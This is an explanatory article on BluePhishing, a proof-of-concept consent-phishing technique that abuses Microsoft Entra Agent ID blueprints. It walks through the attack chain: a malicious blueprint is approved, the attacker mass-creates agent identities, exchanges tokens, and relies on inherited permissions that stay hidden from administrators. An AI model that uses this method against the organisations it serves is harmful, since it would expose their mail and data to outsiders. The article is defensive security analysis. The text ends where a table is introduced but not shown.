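# BluePhishing and the approval of malicious AI agents in Microsoft Entra

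## How companies approve outside apps and AI agents in Microsoft's cloud

BluePhishing is a technique for gaining accounts inside a company's Microsoft cloud. An attacker persuades someone at the company to use a genuine Microsoft page to approve a malicious template for AI agents. Researchers at the security company Proofpoint described the technique in a report. Proofpoint demonstrated a proof of concept, as IlSoftware.it's *BluePhishing, il phishing cambia bersaglio* points out, and did not report a campaign in progress, although the headline of TechRadar's *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents* attributes the technique to criminals.

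### Tenants, apps and service principals

Every organisation that uses Microsoft's cloud has a tenant there, a separate space with its own users, apps and settings. Microsoft Entra ID, a directory and sign-in service, stores each tenant's accounts and controls what each account can access. Both employees and software need accounts. A scheduling tool, for example, has to identify itself to Entra ID before it can read people's calendars.

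According to Microsoft's developer documentation, an app gets its account in two stages. First, the developer registers the app in their own tenant, called the app's home tenant. The registration holds a globally unique identifier, a description of the data the app might need, and the app's credentials, which are secrets or certificates that serve as its password. The developer also chooses whether the app will work only in the home tenant or in other organisations' tenants as well. Then, in each tenant that uses the app, Entra ID creates a service principal, the account that represents the app and holds its permissions in that tenant.

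In Microsoft's example, a fictional company called Adatum makes a personnel app that two other fictional companies, Contoso and Fabrikam, want to use. When an administrator at each company approves the app, Entra ID creates a service principal in that company's tenant and gives it the permissions the administrator granted. The app then has one registration and three service principals, counting the one in Adatum's own tenant. Contoso now has an account in its directory that Adatum operates, using a credential that Adatum keeps. Contoso can restrict or delete the account, but it cannot control who at Adatum has access to the credential or how well Adatum protects it.

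### Consent and the two kinds of permission

The administrator at Contoso gave OAuth consent, which is a user's or administrator's approval that lets an app access data without being given a password. OAuth is an open standard for sharing access to data between services. Microsoft explained the process in a 2025 blog post, using the example of a county fair app that helps visitors share their plans with friends. The app requests permission to see the user's contacts and send mail in the user's name. The user signs in with the mail provider as usual, then sees a page listing the requested permissions. If the user presses "Accept", the app receives a code and exchanges it for an access token, which lets it see the contacts and send mail.

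The app never sees the user's password. Someone who signs in with a hardware key and then presses "Accept" grants the same access as someone who signs in with a weak password, because in both cases the right person signed in and agreed. The safeguard at this stage is the user's own reading of the consent page. Microsoft says the key details on that page are the list of permissions and the information about the publisher.

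Apps can be given two kinds of permission. A delegated permission lets an app act on behalf of a user, within what that user can access. An application permission lets it act without a user, often across the whole organisation. Microsoft illustrates the difference with Files.Read.All, a permission that exists in both kinds. If an employee called Tom grants it to an app as a delegated permission, the app can read only the files that Tom can open: those he created, those colleagues have shared with him or his team, and those he can access through an administrative role. As an application permission, Files.Read.All lets the app read any file in the organisation, with nobody signed in. Similarly, a delegated mail permission from Tom lets an app read only the mail he can read, while an application permission can give it access to every mailbox in the company.

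Application permissions have ordinary uses, such as letting backup software copy everybody's files at night, when nobody is there to sign in. But these permissions are so broad that most employees cannot approve them. Only holders of two senior roles, Privileged Role Administrator and Global Administrator, can approve them for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs read and change mail, files, directory entries and much else in Microsoft's cloud. Employees can approve many delegated permissions for their own data if company policy allows it, but the more powerful ones often need an administrator's approval. An administrator can also approve a delegated permission once for all users.

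The role of the person who presses "Accept" matters for both kinds of permission. A delegated permission can give an app as much access as the user it acts for, which may be a great deal if that user is a senior administrator. Only an administrator can grant an application permission.

### Why a new password does not withdraw consent

An access token is a short-lived digital pass that lets an app read or change data. Microsoft requires a valid one before an app can open any protected resource. An app with delegated permissions can also obtain a refresh token, which lasts much longer. The app trades it for new access tokens as the old ones expire, so users don't have to approve the app again each time. The consent page lists this as a permission to "Maintain access to data you have given it access to", which is easy to skim past. According to Microsoft, this permission is included with any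 delegated permission.

If Tom has second thoughts about an app and changes his password, whether the app loses access depends on its type. According to Microsoft's table of events that cancel refresh tokens, a password change cancels tokens that an app without its own credential, such as a program on a phone, obtained using the password. It does not cancel the tokens of an app that runs on a server and has its own credential, which the OAuth standard calls a confidential client. An attacker can easily build an app of this type. Changing the password doesn't remove Tom's consent, because the password is only used to verify his identity, while the permission he gave the app is recorded separately.

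An app with application permissions signs in with its own credential, not a user's password, so changing every password in the company would not affect it.

Microsoft's *Detect and Remediate Illicit Consent Grants* warns administrators that the usual remedies of resetting passwords or requiring a second proof of identity at sign-in do not work here, because the app is external to the organisation. Someone has to revoke the consent or disable the app. When Microsoft disables a malicious app across its services, Entra ID refuses all new token requests, but Microsoft's *Protect against consent phishing* notes that access tokens already issued remain valid until they expire.

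### Consent phishing

Consent phishing means tricking someone into approving an attacker's app. Like other phishing, it often begins with an enticing email and a link. The link opens a real provider's consent page, where the victim grants the attacker's app permission instead of entering a password on a fake sign-in page, as in classic phishing.

Much of the advice that companies give their staff is about spotting counterfeit pages, which is of little use when the page is really Microsoft's and the connection is secure. An attacker can still choose the app's name, and Microsoft warns that attackers like to use names and web domains that seem to belong to a legitimate service. It advises users to look instead for a verified publisher, an organisation whose identity Microsoft has checked, and to ask whether the requested permissions fit what the app is supposed to do. Judging permissions is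 harder than checking an address because users need some idea of what the permissions mean.

Microsoft argues in its blog post that users are more vulnerable to consent phishing because it is much less common than password theft and they know less about it. This is plausible, though Microsoft gives no figures. It also observes that a user who finds the app disappointing is unlikely to revoke consent. The app can then keep working in the background after the user has signed out and forgotten about it.

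### Accounts for AI agents

BluePhishing applies consent phishing to AI agents. Microsoft uses "agent" to mean an application that tries to achieve a goal by taking in its context, making decisions and acting on them with the tools available to it. In many agents, a language model makes the decisions. Entra Agent ID is Microsoft's system for giving agents their own accounts and permissions. Microsoft has made it generally available after a preview, and some Microsoft products already rely on it, including Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents.

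For a time, some Microsoft products gave agents ordinary service principals. Microsoft argues that agents need a separate system because service principals suit software that stays in place for years and has a known owner, whereas an agent might exist for a few minutes, and an automated workflow might create and destroy agents thousands of times a day. Companies also want to tell an agent's actions apart from those of a person or an ordinary app, and to shut down a whole class of agents together.

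An agent blueprint is the template from which agent identities are created, and it holds an agent's settings and credentials. Microsoft gives the example of a company that buys or builds a "Sales Assistant Agent". The blueprint records the agent's name, its publisher, the roles it offers and the permissions its agents have, such as reading the signed-in user's calendar. Different sales teams deploy the agent for North America, South America, large customers or startups. Each deployment gets its own account, and because all the accounts come from one blueprint, an administrator can, in one action, set a rule for all of them, remove a permission from them or disable them. Microsoft's launch material told administrators, "Approve a blueprint once, and every agent created from it inherits those settings." If an attacker controls the blueprint, the agents created from it inherit the approved settings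 too.

A blueprint can serve its own tenant only, or its developer can configure it for use in others. When a tenant accepts a blueprint, Entra ID creates a blueprint principal, the account that represents the blueprint in that tenant. It corresponds to the service principal of an ordinary app but has a much narrower role. According to Microsoft, a blueprint can only create and remove agent identities in a tenant, using a special permission named AgentIdentity.CreateAsManager. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports tests that mostly support this. Other permissions that an administrator had granted to a blueprint principal did not appear in the principal's own tokens, except one for managing the user accounts of its agents. The holder of the blueprint needs an agent identity to use the others.

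The agent identity is the account of one agent. It is a special type of service principal that belongs to one tenant, can obtain tokens only there, and has exactly one parent blueprint. It has no credential. One line in Microsoft's description of blueprints says that each agent has its own credentials, but the rest of the documentation contradicts it. Compass Security also tried and failed to add a credential directly to an agent identity or a blueprint principal.

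Some services accept only user accounts, so an agent identity can have a second account, called an agent user account. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity* explains that, with the right licences, this account has a mailbox and file storage, appears in the organisation chart like an employee, and can be mentioned by name in a chat. It cannot have a password, and Microsoft exempts it from the requirement for a second proof of identity because it has no way to provide one. Each agent identity can have at most one agent user account.

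A sponsor is the person or group named as accountable for an agent. Microsoft requires one for every new agent identity and every new blueprint, but not for a new blueprint principal. The sponsor decides whether the company still needs the agent and, in a security incident, helps judge whether its behaviour is expected. A different role, the owner, has technical control and can manage credentials and settings. Sponsors can disable or delete an agent. Compass Security tested whether they could also add credentials, permissions, owners or sponsors, and found that they could add only sponsors. When a program creates an agent identity with no user signed in, the program must name the sponsor. Microsoft's stated rule does not require the sponsor's agreement, so being named is weak evidence that a sponsor knows about the agent.

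The table sets these objects beside those of an ordinary app.

| | Ordinary app | Entra Agent ID |
|---|---|---|
| Template in the developer's tenant | App registration | Agent blueprint |
| Account that represents the template in a customer's tenant | One service principal | One blueprint principal |
| Account that reads and changes data | The same service principal | One or many agent identities |
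| Linked user account | No equivalent | Optional, at most one for each agent identity |
| Place of the credential | Normally the app registration | The blueprint only |

Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains how the differences affect security. An ordinary app has one account in each tenant. A blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in a tenant, with some exceptions, and each may have its own permissions and user account. Keeping all credentials on the blueprint prevents a known attack in which an intruder takes over a service principal by adding a credential to it. However, it also means that a single credential gives access to every account made from the blueprint, in every tenant that has accepted it.

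The risk is greatest with a third-party blueprint, which is owned by a different tenant from the one where its agents work. If Adatum had sold Contoso an agent instead of a personnel app, the agent identities would be accounts in Contoso's directory, but the credential for all of them would be in Adatum's tenant. According to Compass Security, accepting such a blueprint takes two approvals. The first creates the blueprint principal in the customer's tenant, and the second grants that principal the permissions the blueprint requests.

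Delegated permissions granted to a blueprint principal can pass to all its agent identities, including those created after the approval. These are called inheritable permissions, and they depend on two conditions. The blueprint must list the permission as one that agents may inherit, or declare that they may inherit everything granted for a given service, such as Microsoft Graph. Someone in the customer's tenant must also have granted the permission to the blueprint principal. With a third-party blueprint, the outside developer alone controls the first condition, so the customer decides only the second. Entra ID adds inherited permissions when it issues a token, and Datadog Security Labs notes that they do not appear on the agent identities that inherit them. An administrator therefore has to check the blueprint and its principal to see what such an agent can do.

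### How an agent identity obtains a token

An agent's account has no credential of its own, so a program that holds the credential of the agent's blueprint makes the authentication requests. The blueprint itself is an entry in a directory, although Microsoft's documentation tends to describe it as authenticating for its agents.

Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* describes the two requests an agent's program makes to get access without a user. In the first, the program sends Entra ID the blueprint's credential and specifies which agent identity it will act as. Entra ID returns an exchange token, which serves only as a credential for the second request. In that request, the program identifies itself with the agent identity's identifier, supplies the exchange token where an ordinary app would supply its secret, and names the service it needs, such as Microsoft Graph. Entra ID checks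 that the exchange token comes from that agent identity's parent blueprint. If it does, Entra ID issues an access token, which lets the program use the service with the agent identity's permissions.

The exchange lets a program use the blueprint's credential to act with the agent identity's permissions until the token expires. In one of Compass Security's tests, the token lasted about ten minutes. The program can repeat the exchange to get a new one for as long as the credential and the accounts remain in place. According to Microsoft, the tenant's sign-in records show the agent identity as the actor, even though the program authenticated with the blueprint's credential.

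Two variations of the exchange handle delegated permissions, which an agent can use only on behalf of a user. If the agent assists a person, that person signs in to an ordinary application, and the agent uses the person's token to obtain its own. If the agent has a user account, the program can add a third step to the two-step exchange. According to Microsoft, it presents the tokens from the first two steps and receives a third, which lets it act as the agent's user account. Someone must first authorise the agent identity to act for that account.

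None of the three routes has the agent sign in on a web page, which Microsoft doesn't allow any agent to do. Consent therefore works differently than it did for the county fair app, which received a code it could exchange for a token when the user pressed "Accept". According to Microsoft's instructions for developers, a blueprint's consent request records the consent but returns no token. The developer's program fetches tokens later with the blueprint's credential, from wherever the program runs. The person who approved the blueprint doesn't see this traffic and doesn't need to be online for it.

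Software can get a token for an agent identity without involving an AI model. Microsoft defines agent identities as "identity accounts", and Entra ID checks the credential, the link between the blueprint and the agent identity, and the permissions, but not what kind of software is making the request. Compass Security's tester adapted an existing command-line tool to make the two requests and received a working token for an agent identity with no model behind it.

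In BluePhishing, a deceived employee or administrator lets a blueprint principal into the company, and the attacker's program can then request more accounts from Entra ID. News reports on the attack are easy to misread. When TechRadar writes of malicious agents that enter a company and can "clone" themselves into a swarm of bots, each clone is one of these additional accounts. The attacker may connect a language model to the accounts or run them from a plain script, and the tokens are the same in either case.

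## The BluePhishing experiment, step by step

Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) is subtitled "Initial Access via Third-Party Agent Blueprint Consent". Initial access is the security industry's term for an attacker's first foothold in an organisation. The report's first key takeaway is that Microsoft's agent system closely mirrors its older system for apps and can be abused in many of the same ways.

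Proofpoint dated the report 7 November 2026 and revised it on 9 November. The technology press covered it within days. In *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами*, a detailed account for the Russian security news site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) states that the scheme has so far worked only in an experiment.

### From the blueprint to the data

The attacker starts in their own tenant. According to TechRadar, they create a blueprint, set up its credential, choose the permissions it will request, and make it available for other organisations to approve. The target company takes no part in this and cannot see it. SC Media's *OAuth token abuse* notes that in ordinary consent phishing, too, the attacker registers the app in their own tenant, so no registration event appears in the victim's records. The approval leaves the first trace in the target company's tenant.

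According to Antipov, Microsoft announced in notice MC1506733 that it planned to let ordinary Entra users create blueprints by default from November 2026. He thinks this widens the potential attack surface. The change makes little difference to BluePhishing, because an attacker who runs their own tenant can already create blueprints there. It could help an intruder who has taken over an ordinary employee's account at a respectable company and wants to create the blueprint under that company's name.

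Once the blueprint is ready, the attacker creates a link to Microsoft's own approval page and sends it to someone at the target company. TechRadar mentions email, social networks and instant messaging as possible channels. The attacker has to deceive this person into agreeing, which technical skill can't guarantee.

If the person approves, Entra ID creates a blueprint principal in the company's tenant. According to Antipov, Proofpoint observed that this principal automatically receives permission to create agent identities and that the company cannot revoke this permission separately.

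The press accounts describe a single approval at this point, but Compass Security counted two in its tests some months earlier. Microsoft may have changed the process in between, or the journalists may have simplified it. If there are two, a victim who stopped after the first would have admitted an account that can create agent identities but has not yet received the permissions the attacker wanted for them.

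The attacker's program now uses the blueprint's credential to request a new agent identity in the company's tenant. IlSoftware.it describes the resulting accounts as local to that tenant, although the credential used to create them belongs to the original blueprint. The program can repeat the request until it reaches Microsoft's limit of 250.

Finally, the program carries out the token exchange described in the previous section and presents the access token to Microsoft Graph. Antipov writes that Proofpoint used this access to read information about users and groups. He says this right after explaining that a blueprint's owner can request permissions in advance for new agents to inherit, so the access probably came from inherited permissions.

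Information about users and groups is less sensitive than mail or files, and employees see some of it whenever they look up a colleague in the company address book. Group names and memberships may still show an attacker who handles payments or maintains the computer systems, and therefore whom to approach next. What else the attacker can extract depends on the permissions the victim approved, although TechRadar writes that they can extract data from different resources "as they please". Reading users and groups does not demonstrate the theft of a mailbox.

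Inheritable permissions are delegated permissions, which an agent can use only on behalf of a user. If Proofpoint did read the data through inherited permissions, its agent identity must have been acting for someone. Antipov, TechRadar and IlSoftware.it do not explain who that was or how the program obtained a token for that user. A deceived employee's approval does not supply one, because Microsoft's consent page for blueprints records the consent without returning a token.

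### What the attacker must know beforehand

The attacker needs the identifier of the target's tenant, which specifies the organisation's directory where the new accounts should go, and a user to name as the agent's sponsor. According to Antipov, Proofpoint's researchers point out that an outsider can learn such identifiers without breaking in anywhere. A company therefore cannot rely on either being secret.

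Antipov links the second item to the sponsor. This fits Microsoft's rules better than TechRadar's account, because the attacker's program has to name a sponsor for each new agent identity. TechRadar describes the item as details of an existing user whom the attacker can target, which suggests that its purpose is to choose a victim for the message.

The sponsor can be someone other than the person who approves the blueprint. A clerk might approve it while the attacker names as sponsor a department head who never received a message about it. The company's directory would then list the department head as accountable for the attacker's agent. This could make the agent look legitimate to a colleague who only glances at the entry, but it could also expose the attack if an investigator calls the department head and learns that they have never heard of the agent.

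### The same request to an employee and to an administrator

The outcome depends heavily on who approves the agent. Suppose a company called Halden Furniture has 500 employees, including four administrators. An attacker builds a blueprint for what appears to be an assistant that summarises correspondence, then sends a link to Marta, who buys timber for the company.

TechRadar notes that ordinary users may be able to approve certain delegated permissions, depending on company policy. If Halden does not let employees approve outside agents, Marta cannot complete the approval and the attack on her stops there. Suppose instead that Halden lets employees give an agent access to their own mail, and that Marta approves.

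The attacker can now seek access to only Marta's mailbox. Her approval is not enough by itself, because the attacker's agent also needs a token that represents her. Microsoft's documented process for an agent that assists a person would also require her to sign in to the agent's application. She might well do so, since she expects to use the assistant.

Creating more agents does not give the attacker access to more mail. If the attacker's program creates 250 agent identities and every one inherits the permission Marta approved, they can all read her mailbox, but none can read her manager's. The extra identities may help the attacker keep access after a partial clean-up, in which someone at Halden deletes a suspicious agent but leaves the blueprint principal in place.

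Marta's access limits the harm an attacker can do, but that harm could still be substantial. Her mailbox holds supplier contracts, prices and invoices, so an attacker could learn when Halden expects to pay a large bill and send a false invoice at that time.

Now suppose the attacker sends the request to Jonas, one of the four administrators, who holds the Global Administrator role. Halden's policy on employee approvals would not stop him from approving it. When Microsoft was about to update its consent policy in late October 2025, Datadog Security Labs wrote of an earlier consent attack that administrators could still be targets, because the policy for users does not affect what administrators can approve.

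The attacker can ask Jonas for an application permission to read mail throughout the organisation. If he agrees, the attacker's program can use an agent identity to read all 500 mailboxes, with no employee signed in. That includes Marta's mailbox, even if she has never received a suspicious message and has followed all of Halden's security advice.

Jonas could also approve a delegated permission on behalf of all employees, with a result between the other two cases. The agent would still have to act for a particular person each time, so it couldn't read every mailbox on its own. But because Jonas had already granted the permission, the other 499 employees wouldn't be asked for it when they signed in to the attacker's application, and would have no chance to notice something odd in the list and refuse.

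Marta cannot let a blueprint principal create user accounts for its agents. According to Microsoft, this requires a separate permission that only an administrator can grant. With that permission and the right licences, an attacker's agent could have its own mailbox and appear in Halden's organisation chart.

An administrator's powers depend on their role. Datadog Security Labs lists Application Administrators and Cloud Application Administrators among the possible targets of consent attacks, but neither role can approve application permissions for Microsoft Graph. If Jonas held one of those roles, the attacker could not use this method to get access to every mailbox through him.

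### Permissions that do not appear in the portal

Proofpoint also looked at what a company could find out after an approval. Antipov writes that in its tests, inherited delegated permissions appeared neither in Entra's web portal nor in Microsoft Graph, which administrators query through scripts. Administrators would normally check these two places. IlSoftware.it reports, slightly more narrowly, that some inherited permissions were missing from both and that only examining the tokens in use revealed them.

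Suppose a colleague of Jonas's becomes suspicious of an agent and opens its entry in the portal. The list of permissions could be empty even though the agent can read Marta's mail. The colleague might reasonably conclude that the agent is harmless, or that someone never finished setting it up. An export through Microsoft Graph would not correct the mistake, because it would also omit the inherited permission.

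The finding fits what Datadog Security Labs had already noted about the entries for agent identities. The company may still have a record of the approval. For ordinary apps, SC Media lists separate events for the new service principal, the consent and the delegated permission grant. TechRadar quotes Proofpoint as saying that agent and blueprint events appear in the audit log in a similar way, so someone who finds the right entries may learn what Marta approved.

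Halden's staff would have the record of Marta's consent in their own tenant, but it would not fully show what the agents can do. Whether the agents inherit a permission depends partly on how the blueprint's owner configured it. In BluePhishing the owner is the attacker, and that configuration would be in the attacker's tenant.

Examining tokens is also easier for a researcher than for a defender. Proofpoint presumably controlled the program that requested the tokens in its experiment, so it could open one and read the permissions inside. In a real attack, the attacker's program would receive the tokens, so Halden would have to work from its logs and from the requests that reached its mail and files.

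After someone approves a malicious request on a genuine page, an administrator can inspect the resulting account and see no sign of its permissions. This may be Proofpoint's most useful finding for readers who already know about consent phishing, because it is more specific than the known risk that people will approve such requests, and Microsoft could fix it by changing what it displays. The finding applies to the portal and Microsoft Graph as they were during the tests, so it may soon be out of date.

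### What the experiment did not measure

Antipov reports that there is no evidence so far of anyone using BluePhishing in a real attack. This is some reason to think that the technique was not widespread in early November 2026, but a weaker one than it would be for an attack that leaves obvious damage. Companies may not have been looking for malicious blueprints before Proofpoint described them, and the missing permissions would make a case harder to recognise.

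The experiment examines what Entra ID does after someone approves a malicious blueprint. A researcher can establish that by knowingly approving one in a test tenant, but this doesn't show whether someone who didn't know it was malicious would approve it. The accounts by Antipov, TechRadar and IlSoftware.it give no figure for how many people would.

The chance that at least one employee approves the request depends heavily on the missing approval rate. If *n* employees receive the request and each independently approves it with probability *p*, the probability of at least one approval is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a message to all 500 people at Halden, that probability would be over 99% if one in a hundred recipients approved, about 39% if one in a thousand did, and about 5% if one in ten thousand did. The experiment provides no evidence for one of these rates over another.

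An attacker who targets only administrators has a lower chance of getting an approval. With four administrators and an approval rate of one in a hundred, the same formula gives about a 4% probability of at least one approval. Administrators might be more careful than that rate implies, or less careful because they approve so many requests. An administrator's approval has the widest reach, but the experiment doesn't establish whether targeting only administrators would be more profitable.

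The calculation overstates the attacker's chances by treating employees' decisions as independent. If one employee reports the message within minutes, the security team may warn the other 499. The formula also leaves out messages that filters remove and approvals that company policy blocks. It may understate the chances of an attacker who has studied the company and writes to a few well-chosen people, because a rate measured on a mass mailing would be a poor guide to how they respond.

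The press accounts do not report whether Proofpoint used Microsoft's default settings or relaxed some of them, or how many tenants it tried, so it is unclear how typical the test tenant was. They also do not report whether Proofpoint created 250 agent identities. Antipov and TechRadar give 250 as the number one blueprint can support. Microsoft's documentation lists the same number as a limit, so the figure could have come from there rather than from a test.

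Proofpoint sells phishing protection and tools for supervising AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to a new danger like this. That is a reason to be careful about any suggestion that the danger is urgent. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the mechanism, because Datadog Security Labs had already demonstrated the central part, that someone who controls a blueprint in one tenant can authenticate as its agents in another. In Datadog's scenario the attacker takes over a blueprint that the victim already uses, while in Proofpoint's the attacker owns the blueprint from the start and has to persuade someone to accept it.

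### Disclosure to Microsoft

Proofpoint told Microsoft about the technique before publishing the details, according to Antipov. He does not give the date or report a reply from Microsoft, and TechRadar and IlSoftware.it quote no reply either.

Microsoft responded publicly to CoPhish, a similar technique in which an agent made with Copilot Studio leads people to a malicious app. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked*, the company said the technique relies on social engineering, or manipulating people, and that it was "evaluating additional safeguards to help organizations prevent misuse". The statement was about CoPhish, not BluePhishing.

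Microsoft could regard a deceived person's approval as misuse of a system that works as designed, since companies need some way to accept agents from outside developers. The missing permissions would be harder to defend this way, because an administrator who reviews an agent gets incomplete information even though no one has deceived them. Microsoft has not commented, and a proper response would have to say whether it considers either one a fault that it should correct.

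### How the headlines compare with the research

The TechRadar headline on BluePhishing describes a new scam in which criminals "spoof AI agents" to enter companies, but the article gives no example of a criminal doing so. Its summary fairly describes researchers showing that an attacker could abuse blueprints, and the text credits Proofpoint. A reader who saw only the headline would think such crimes were already widespread, which the article does not report.

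"Spoof" is also misleading because it means to imitate, and nobody in the reported experiment imitated an agent that Halden or any other company already used. The attacker makes a new blueprint and asks for permission to bring it in. A real attacker might well name it after a familiar product, or something close to it, as attackers do with ordinary apps, but the attack chain works without that. The article itself explains that the approval page is genuine.

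Whoever holds the blueprint's credential creates each agent identity separately. The second agent is therefore not a copy of the first, and TechRadar is wrong that a malicious agent can "clone" itself once inside. According to Antipov, the permission to create more identities goes to the object that represents the blueprint, before the attacker has created any agent identity. TechRadar instead writes that the AI agent receives this permission.

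A defender who mistakenly thinks the agents copy themselves may hunt for them one by one, or look for an AI model that has escaped its instructions. Deleting the agents would leave the blueprint principal in place, and the attacker's program could then request more agents. To stop new agents from appearing, Microsoft instructs companies to disable the blueprint principal or remove it from the tenant.

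Neither the link nor the approval prompt has to be fake, but the permissions listed in the prompt can still be a warning sign. A request to read every mailbox should look strange coming from an assistant that supposedly summarises one person's correspondence, though people may not notice it. TechRadar overlooks this when it says that nothing about the link or the prompt suggests phishing.

Other outlets were more careful. eSecurity Planet's *BluePhishing* (2026) says in its headline that one approval "could" open access to Microsoft's cloud, and its summary attributes the demonstration to researchers. TecnoAndroid's Italian article *Microsoft Entra Agent ID, il phishing ora punta agli agenti AI* states that Proofpoint's analysis is based on a proof of concept and does not report a criminal campaign.

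An earlier TecnoAndroid article, *BluePhishing, un solo consenso OAuth crea centinaia di agenti AI*, was less clear. It describes hundreds of identities under attackers' control without mentioning that the work was an experiment, so a reader might not know whether BluePhishing had ever happened to anyone. It does correctly explain that the attack exploits the trust placed in an approval, not a hidden error in the code.

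Antipov says in his first paragraph that the scheme has been tested only in an experiment, and he gives the number of accounts as "up to 250". His headline, which translates as "250 agents in the cloud, and all with someone else's rights", makes that maximum sound like something that happened. The number is an odd choice for a headline anyway, because finding a single agent identity with permission to read all of Halden's mail would be far worse than finding 250 that could read only Marta's.

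## What Microsoft's documentation says about the rules the attack uses

BluePhishing depends on rules that Microsoft published months before Proofpoint's report. A Microsoft guide for administrators lists the ways an agent blueprint can enter a tenant. One is the consent page, which the guide says is typically used by employees and other members of the organisation.

When someone first signs in to an outside developer's agent, Entra ID shows a page where they can add the agent to the tenant. Approval creates the blueprint principal. In Microsoft's example of a non-Microsoft agent, the agent then creates its own identity through Microsoft Graph. Microsoft's documentation for its Chinese cloud still described the process this way in September 2026. BluePhishing follows the same steps with a dishonest developer.

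Microsoft also intends blueprints to be used across tenants. It expects developers to publish them in its catalogues, from which customers can add them. A link in a message bypasses the catalogues, but the administrators' guide does not restrict the consent page to agents listed there.

Microsoft's documentation is less clear about how an agent may ask for access to a user's data. In June 2026, Microsoft told developers that an agent could send a user a consent link, such as in a chat message. *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), an entry in a log of edits to Microsoft's documentation, records a different rule from August, under which neither agent identities nor blueprints can start interactive consent and someone must approve delegated permissions in advance. Taken literally, this rule would stop Marta from approving an agent's access to her mailbox herself. But Microsoft's guide still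 describes employees adding agents through the consent page, and Proofpoint reported a working approval link in November, though it may have run its test before August. The new rule may cover only requests from agents already in the tenant.

### The permission to create agents

Every blueprint principal automatically receives the AgentIdentity.CreateAsManager permission, which lets it create, update and delete agent identities. Microsoft confirms that nobody can revoke this permission and that an administrator has to disable or remove the principal instead.

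CreateAsManager is an application permission, and normally only a senior administrator can grant application permissions for Microsoft Graph. If Marta approves a blueprint, her approval triggers the grant of CreateAsManager, though she has no authority to grant it herself.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because the permission does not give access to any mail or files. Creating and removing agents is the principal's main function, so revoking the permission would have much the same effect as disabling the principal. Still, Microsoft requires an administrator to grant the separate permission to create user accounts for agents, and lets administrators revoke it. Microsoft could have required a similar decision before an outside blueprint creates its first agent identity.

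The agents cannot create more agents. In January 2026, Microsoft listed CreateAsManager among the permissions that agent identities are not allowed to hold. This is further evidence against TechRadar's description of agents that clone themselves.

Microsoft describes the limit of 250 in two ways. The administrators' guide limits each blueprint principal to 250 agent identities. Microsoft's answers to common questions apply the limit to each blueprint, and only when a non-Microsoft platform creates the agents without a signed-in user. Microsoft's own platforms, such as Copilot Studio, are exempt. An attacker's program would normally be subject to the limit. The difference matters only to an attacker with victims in several tenants, who could create 250 agents in each tenant under the first version but perhaps only 250 in total under the second. Both versions restrict outside developers, although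 headlines presented the number as a measure of the attack's power.

### How permissions pass down to agents

A developer can list the permissions a blueprint's agents need on the blueprint itself. Microsoft calls this list "required resource access", and administrators see it when they review the agent. The developer separately chooses which permissions agents may inherit. According to Microsoft, neither setting grants access until someone in the customer's tenant approves the permission.

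For each service, such as Microsoft Graph, the developer can let agents inherit all of the blueprint's permissions or none. Microsoft confirms that "all" includes permissions granted after the original approval. If Jonas approves another permission for a blueprint in March, the agents created from that blueprint in January receive it too, without a new prompt.

Antipov describes the inherited permissions in Proofpoint's tests as delegated, but Microsoft's rules also let agents inherit application permissions, which they can use with nobody signed in. The developer can switch inheritance on or off separately for each kind. If the researchers approved the blueprint as administrators of their test tenant, an inherited application permission could explain how Proofpoint read information about users and groups without a token for a particular person.

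Microsoft illustrates the purpose of inheritance with the example of a developer, Mateo, who builds an agent that helps new employees. A company deploys the agent in several business units, and an administrator approves the permissions once instead of once per unit. Another developer, Lin, builds an agent for sensitive administrative tasks and leaves inheritance off so that each installation needs a new decision. This protects the customer, but the developer controls the setting, and an attacker would turn inheritance on.

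A developer can also ask for a permission that is missing from the declared list. The agents inherit it if the consent request names it and the service is inheritable. Microsoft intends this for optional features, such as letting a help desk agent post messages later. An administrator who had checked only the declared list would miss the permission unless they noticed it in the consent request.

By May 2026, Microsoft had also documented that inherited permissions are visible only in tokens. IlSoftware.it reports this as a finding from Proofpoint's tests. Proofpoint confirmed a known limitation and showed how it could help an attacker. Few administrators are likely to have read the note where Microsoft mentions it.

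### Powers that agents may not hold

Microsoft bars agents from the most powerful roles in Entra ID, including Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator and User Administrator. It also blocks some Graph permissions that would let an agent manage every user account, every app or the assignment of roles. An administrator cannot override these blocks, so Jonas could not approve those permissions for an agent even if an attacker deceived him.

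Microsoft describes the remaining roles as lower-privileged and gives a reader role as an example. The list of more than 80 permitted roles includes many of that sort, but also Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator and Teams Administrator, whose holders run a company's mail, document sites and chat. Approving a blueprint does not assign any of these roles, so an attacker would also have to persuade an administrator to assign one.

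Microsoft has also changed the restrictions. In June 2026 it did not allow custom roles for agents. By early November it allowed them, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page in the same log of edits.

Microsoft's January 2026 list of blocked Graph permissions has 59 entries. It includes broad access to files, sites and chats, each in delegated form, application form or both. It does not include permission to read mail in either form. On that evidence, Jonas could still have approved an agent that reads all 500 mailboxes at Halden.

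### Who can approve an agent by default

According to Microsoft's guide, the app consent policies for ordinary apps also apply to the consent page for agents. These policies have become much stricter since the middle of 2025. In April 2025, Microsoft let users approve any permission that did not specifically require an administrator's approval, and gave an app's access to the user's own mailbox as an example.

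The changes apply to companies that let Microsoft manage their consent policy, which is the default for new tenants. Microsoft promises at least 30 days' notice of updates. Microsoft (2025) announced the first change in June 2025, and it took effect between mid-July and August. The announcement suggested that employees under this policy would no longer be able to approve outside apps' access to files and sites. The September version of the rules was narrower, blocking employees from approving four permissions that covered all the files or sites a user could reach, but not Files.Read, which lets an app read the user's own files.

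Microsoft next scheduled an extension of its default app consent policy to mail, Teams chats and meetings for the end of October to late November 2025 (*Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs*, 2025). The update blocked 20 additional permissions (Topedia Blog, *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions*). Microsoft (2026) then added eight permissions for contacts, tasks and information about people to the blocked list, with a rollout from early June to early July 2026.

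Employees can still approve mail access for a few popular mail programs. *Manage App Consent Policies* (2026) lists six, including Apple Mail and Thunderbird. The policy matches programs by application identifier, so naming a blueprint "Thunderbird" would not let an attacker use this exception.

The table shows the position under the Microsoft-managed policy, as far as these notices describe it.

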